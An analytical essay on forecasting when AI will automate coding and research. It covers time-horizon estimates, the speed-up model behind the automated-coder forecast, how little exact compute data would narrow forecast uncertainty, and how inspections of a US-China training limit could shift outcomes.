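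Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore less impressive than it appeared. Above 30 minutes, where today's best models are, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, as METR had assumed.

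Estimates of a single model's abilities can be very imprecise. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. Even though anyone could use the model, the uncertainty about its abilities corresponds to more time than a threefold error in the leader's compute.

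It is also unclear how well the tasks represent real research. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. METR's newer tests include work that needs judgment, such as designing evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark extrapolations and real work at OpenAI, which amounts to 18 months of progress at METR's rate.

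### The inputs behind the automated-coder forecast

Forecasters also have to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo reduced this requirement from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. With the four-month doubling time he was using, this judgment brought the date forward by about six months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers with AI work u times as fast as they would without it, the simplest version assumes that u − 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that u was 2 in August 2026, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require u = 20. The wait is then

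5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Programmers are already 4 times as fast, as an Anthropic staff survey found | 13 months |
| Programmers are only 1.04 times as fast, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
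| An automated coder requires a 32-fold speed-up | 25 months |

Uncertainty about the present speed-up alone spreads the forecast dates over 31 months. Some of the remaining disagreement doesn't correspond to a precise parameter. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought their biggest difference from Kokotajlo, outside the model's explicit inputs, was in their intuitions about how far to extrapolate recent progress in coding.

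Compute affects the group's full model because it helps determine how fast AI improves, but the forecasters do not seem to consider precise compute data urgent. In August, Halstead described the model's input data as somewhat rough and said nobody had updated them since December, although he had since come to expect more investment in AI.

### What exact knowledge of compute would add

The threshold model can show how much of the uncertainty comes from present compute. Express the threshold T and the leader's compute C as powers of ten, and let σ_T and σ_C be their standard deviations, which measure how far the true values are likely to be from the central estimates. If the two errors are unrelated and compute grows g-fold a year, the standard deviation of the date is

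√(σ_T² + σ_C²) / log₁₀ g years.

Suppose σ_T is 1.5, so the threshold has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 30 of the central estimate. Let σ_C be 0.3, or a factor of two. This is generous, since Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind's compute implies only about 0.12. With 4.5-fold annual growth, the result is

√(1.5² + 0.3²) / 0.653 = 2.34 years.

If forecasters knew the leader's compute exactly, σ_C would be zero and the standard deviation would fall by 17 days, to 2.30 years.

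The effect is this small because the formula squares the two uncertainties before adding them, so the larger one accounts for most of the total. Hidden compute would matter more if forecasters knew the threshold more precisely or the amount of compute much less precisely.

| Uncertainty in threshold (powers of ten) | Uncertainty in compute (powers of ten) | Annual growth | Standard deviation of the date | If compute were known exactly |
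|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 4.5-fold | 2.34 years | 2.30 years |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5-fold | 2.76 years | 2.30 years |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.5-fold | 0.89 years | 0.77 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.5-fold | 0.65 years | 0.46 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 years | 0.75 years |

The second row might apply under an agreement that freezes the known leaders, because the largest project could then be one that nobody has found. The last two rows are more relevant when a capability is already close and developers can tell roughly what it will take. Hidden compute then accounts for half the variance, but knowing its exact amount still reduces the standard deviation by only two to four months.

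The calculation may even exaggerate the benefit, because errors in the leader's compute and in the threshold can partly cancel.

### The larger effect on estimates of algorithmic progress

Better compute data would help more by showing how fast methods are improving. Suppose a forecaster estimates the yearly gain from two equally capable models released a year apart. If each model's compute figure has a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten, the ratio between them has one of

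0.3 × √2 = 0.42 powers of ten,

or a factor of 2.7. An apparent threefold gain could easily be anything from 1.1-fold to 8-fold. Averaging over many pairs of models reduces this error, unless the figures for newer models are consistently too low.

Forecasters project the yearly gain from better methods over several years. If a capability would require 1,000 times the leader's current compute with today's methods, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for that gain, 2-fold to 50-fold, implies a wait of 15 to 38 months. If better data narrowed the interval to between 5-fold and 20-fold, the wait would be 18 to 27 months, a range 14 months shorter. In the variance example, knowing present compute exactly narrows an 80 percent range by only about six weeks.

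Any estimate of how far better data on compute could narrow the forecast interval is a guess. Researchers also disagree about how to measure capability and whether methods developed on large clusters would help at smaller scale, and more accurate FLOP counts would not settle either question.

The split between compute and methods matters once one of them stops growing steadily. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts slower growth in training compute. Suppose effective compute now grows 15-fold a year. That could be fivefold from compute and threefold from methods, or the reverse, and the two cases look identical until growth in compute slows. If that growth falls to 2.5-fold, in line with chip production, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes 41 months in the first case and 33 in the second.

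METR's work at Anthropic shows how compute data can help in practice. METR staff spent 11 weeks there and saw internal data on training compute and benchmark scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If it had, the supply of chips would have limited how long the faster pace could last. Ruling out compute growth made the role of AI in research look more important.

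Compute may still matter despite the faster pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the study as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence that AI progress will keep accelerating once AI automates research. Research has sped up without faster growth in compute, which counts against the strictest views about compute bottlenecks. But a shortage of compute for experiments could slow research later, and some new methods may appear only at larger scale. If so, a hidden stock of chips could affect the course of takeoff more than its start date.

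### Learning the facts and enforcing a limit

Inspections can improve a forecast by revealing how much compute exists. They can also make a limit on training enforceable, which changes the date being forecast.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit frontier training, and there is a 10 percent chance that one of them has a covert project. If the project exists, it has an even chance of automating AI research by 2032. The possibility of a covert project therefore adds 5 percentage points to the chance that this capability arrives by then. Inspectors then carry out a search that has an 80 percent chance of finding the project if it exists. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 2 percent, and the possibility adds only about 1 point.

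A clean search is good news, but searching reduces the danger only if somebody acts on what inspectors find. Before the search, there was an 8 percent chance that inspectors would find a project, which accounted for 4 of the original 5 points, and a 2 percent chance that they would miss one, which accounted for the other point. The 4 points would disappear only if governments shut down the project that inspectors found.

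The clean verification result also makes the agreement easier to keep. Suppose that, without any limit, the leading companies would have a 60 percent chance of automating AI research by 2032. A government that saw a 5 percent risk from its rival's covert project might let its own companies race, which would restore most of that 60 percent chance. It would have less reason to do so if the risk were 1 percent. Verification that kept the agreement in place could therefore change the chance of automation by 2032 by more than 50 percentage points, far more than any refinement of the compute estimates would.

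The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves this effect out of its forecasts. Since August, it has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a new agreement would not change the forecasts even if it delayed the capability by ten years.

### When better information widens a forecast

More information can also make forecasters less certain. Someone at the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, reduce uncertainty about when an automated coder will arrive, but that evidence for later dates could increase it. Compute and the human workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about what an automated coder requires would produce a wider range of dates.

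The threshold model shows the same effect. Suppose an audit measured the leader's compute exactly but also found it growing 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. The standard deviation of the forecast date would rise from 2.34 years to 3.77. The new forecast would still be more accurate, because the earlier one was too narrow.

New data can also support several explanations at once. The old and new trends in OpenAI's loss record, for example, imply dates more than two years apart. Even access to a company's internal evidence may not show which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain how to put it together.

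### The data forecasters want

Forecasters do ask for some compute data. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead could not check an earlier prediction about the compute budget of China's largest AI developer because they knew too little about its current size. Halstead also worried that the model did not properly account for a rumored backlog of unused pretraining improvements. OpenAI's loss record later supported that rumor, and Raschka also asked to see the record plotted against training FLOP.

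Other requests concern how efficiently companies use their compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better measure than compute for deciding how fast development should go, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from greater compute efficiency. Kaplan points out that loss can also help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic has been less open about its acceleration. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

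Releasing some useful data would reveal nothing about a company's chips or methods. For example, ErnestScribbler wants METR's records on the human testers, to check whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the measured doubling time could be wrong.

Better measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers would probably help the AI Futures Project most. An earlier METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An AI company could run a better test by randomly choosing which programming tasks its employees do without AI. It would lose some working time, but it could publish the result without disclosing how many chips it has.
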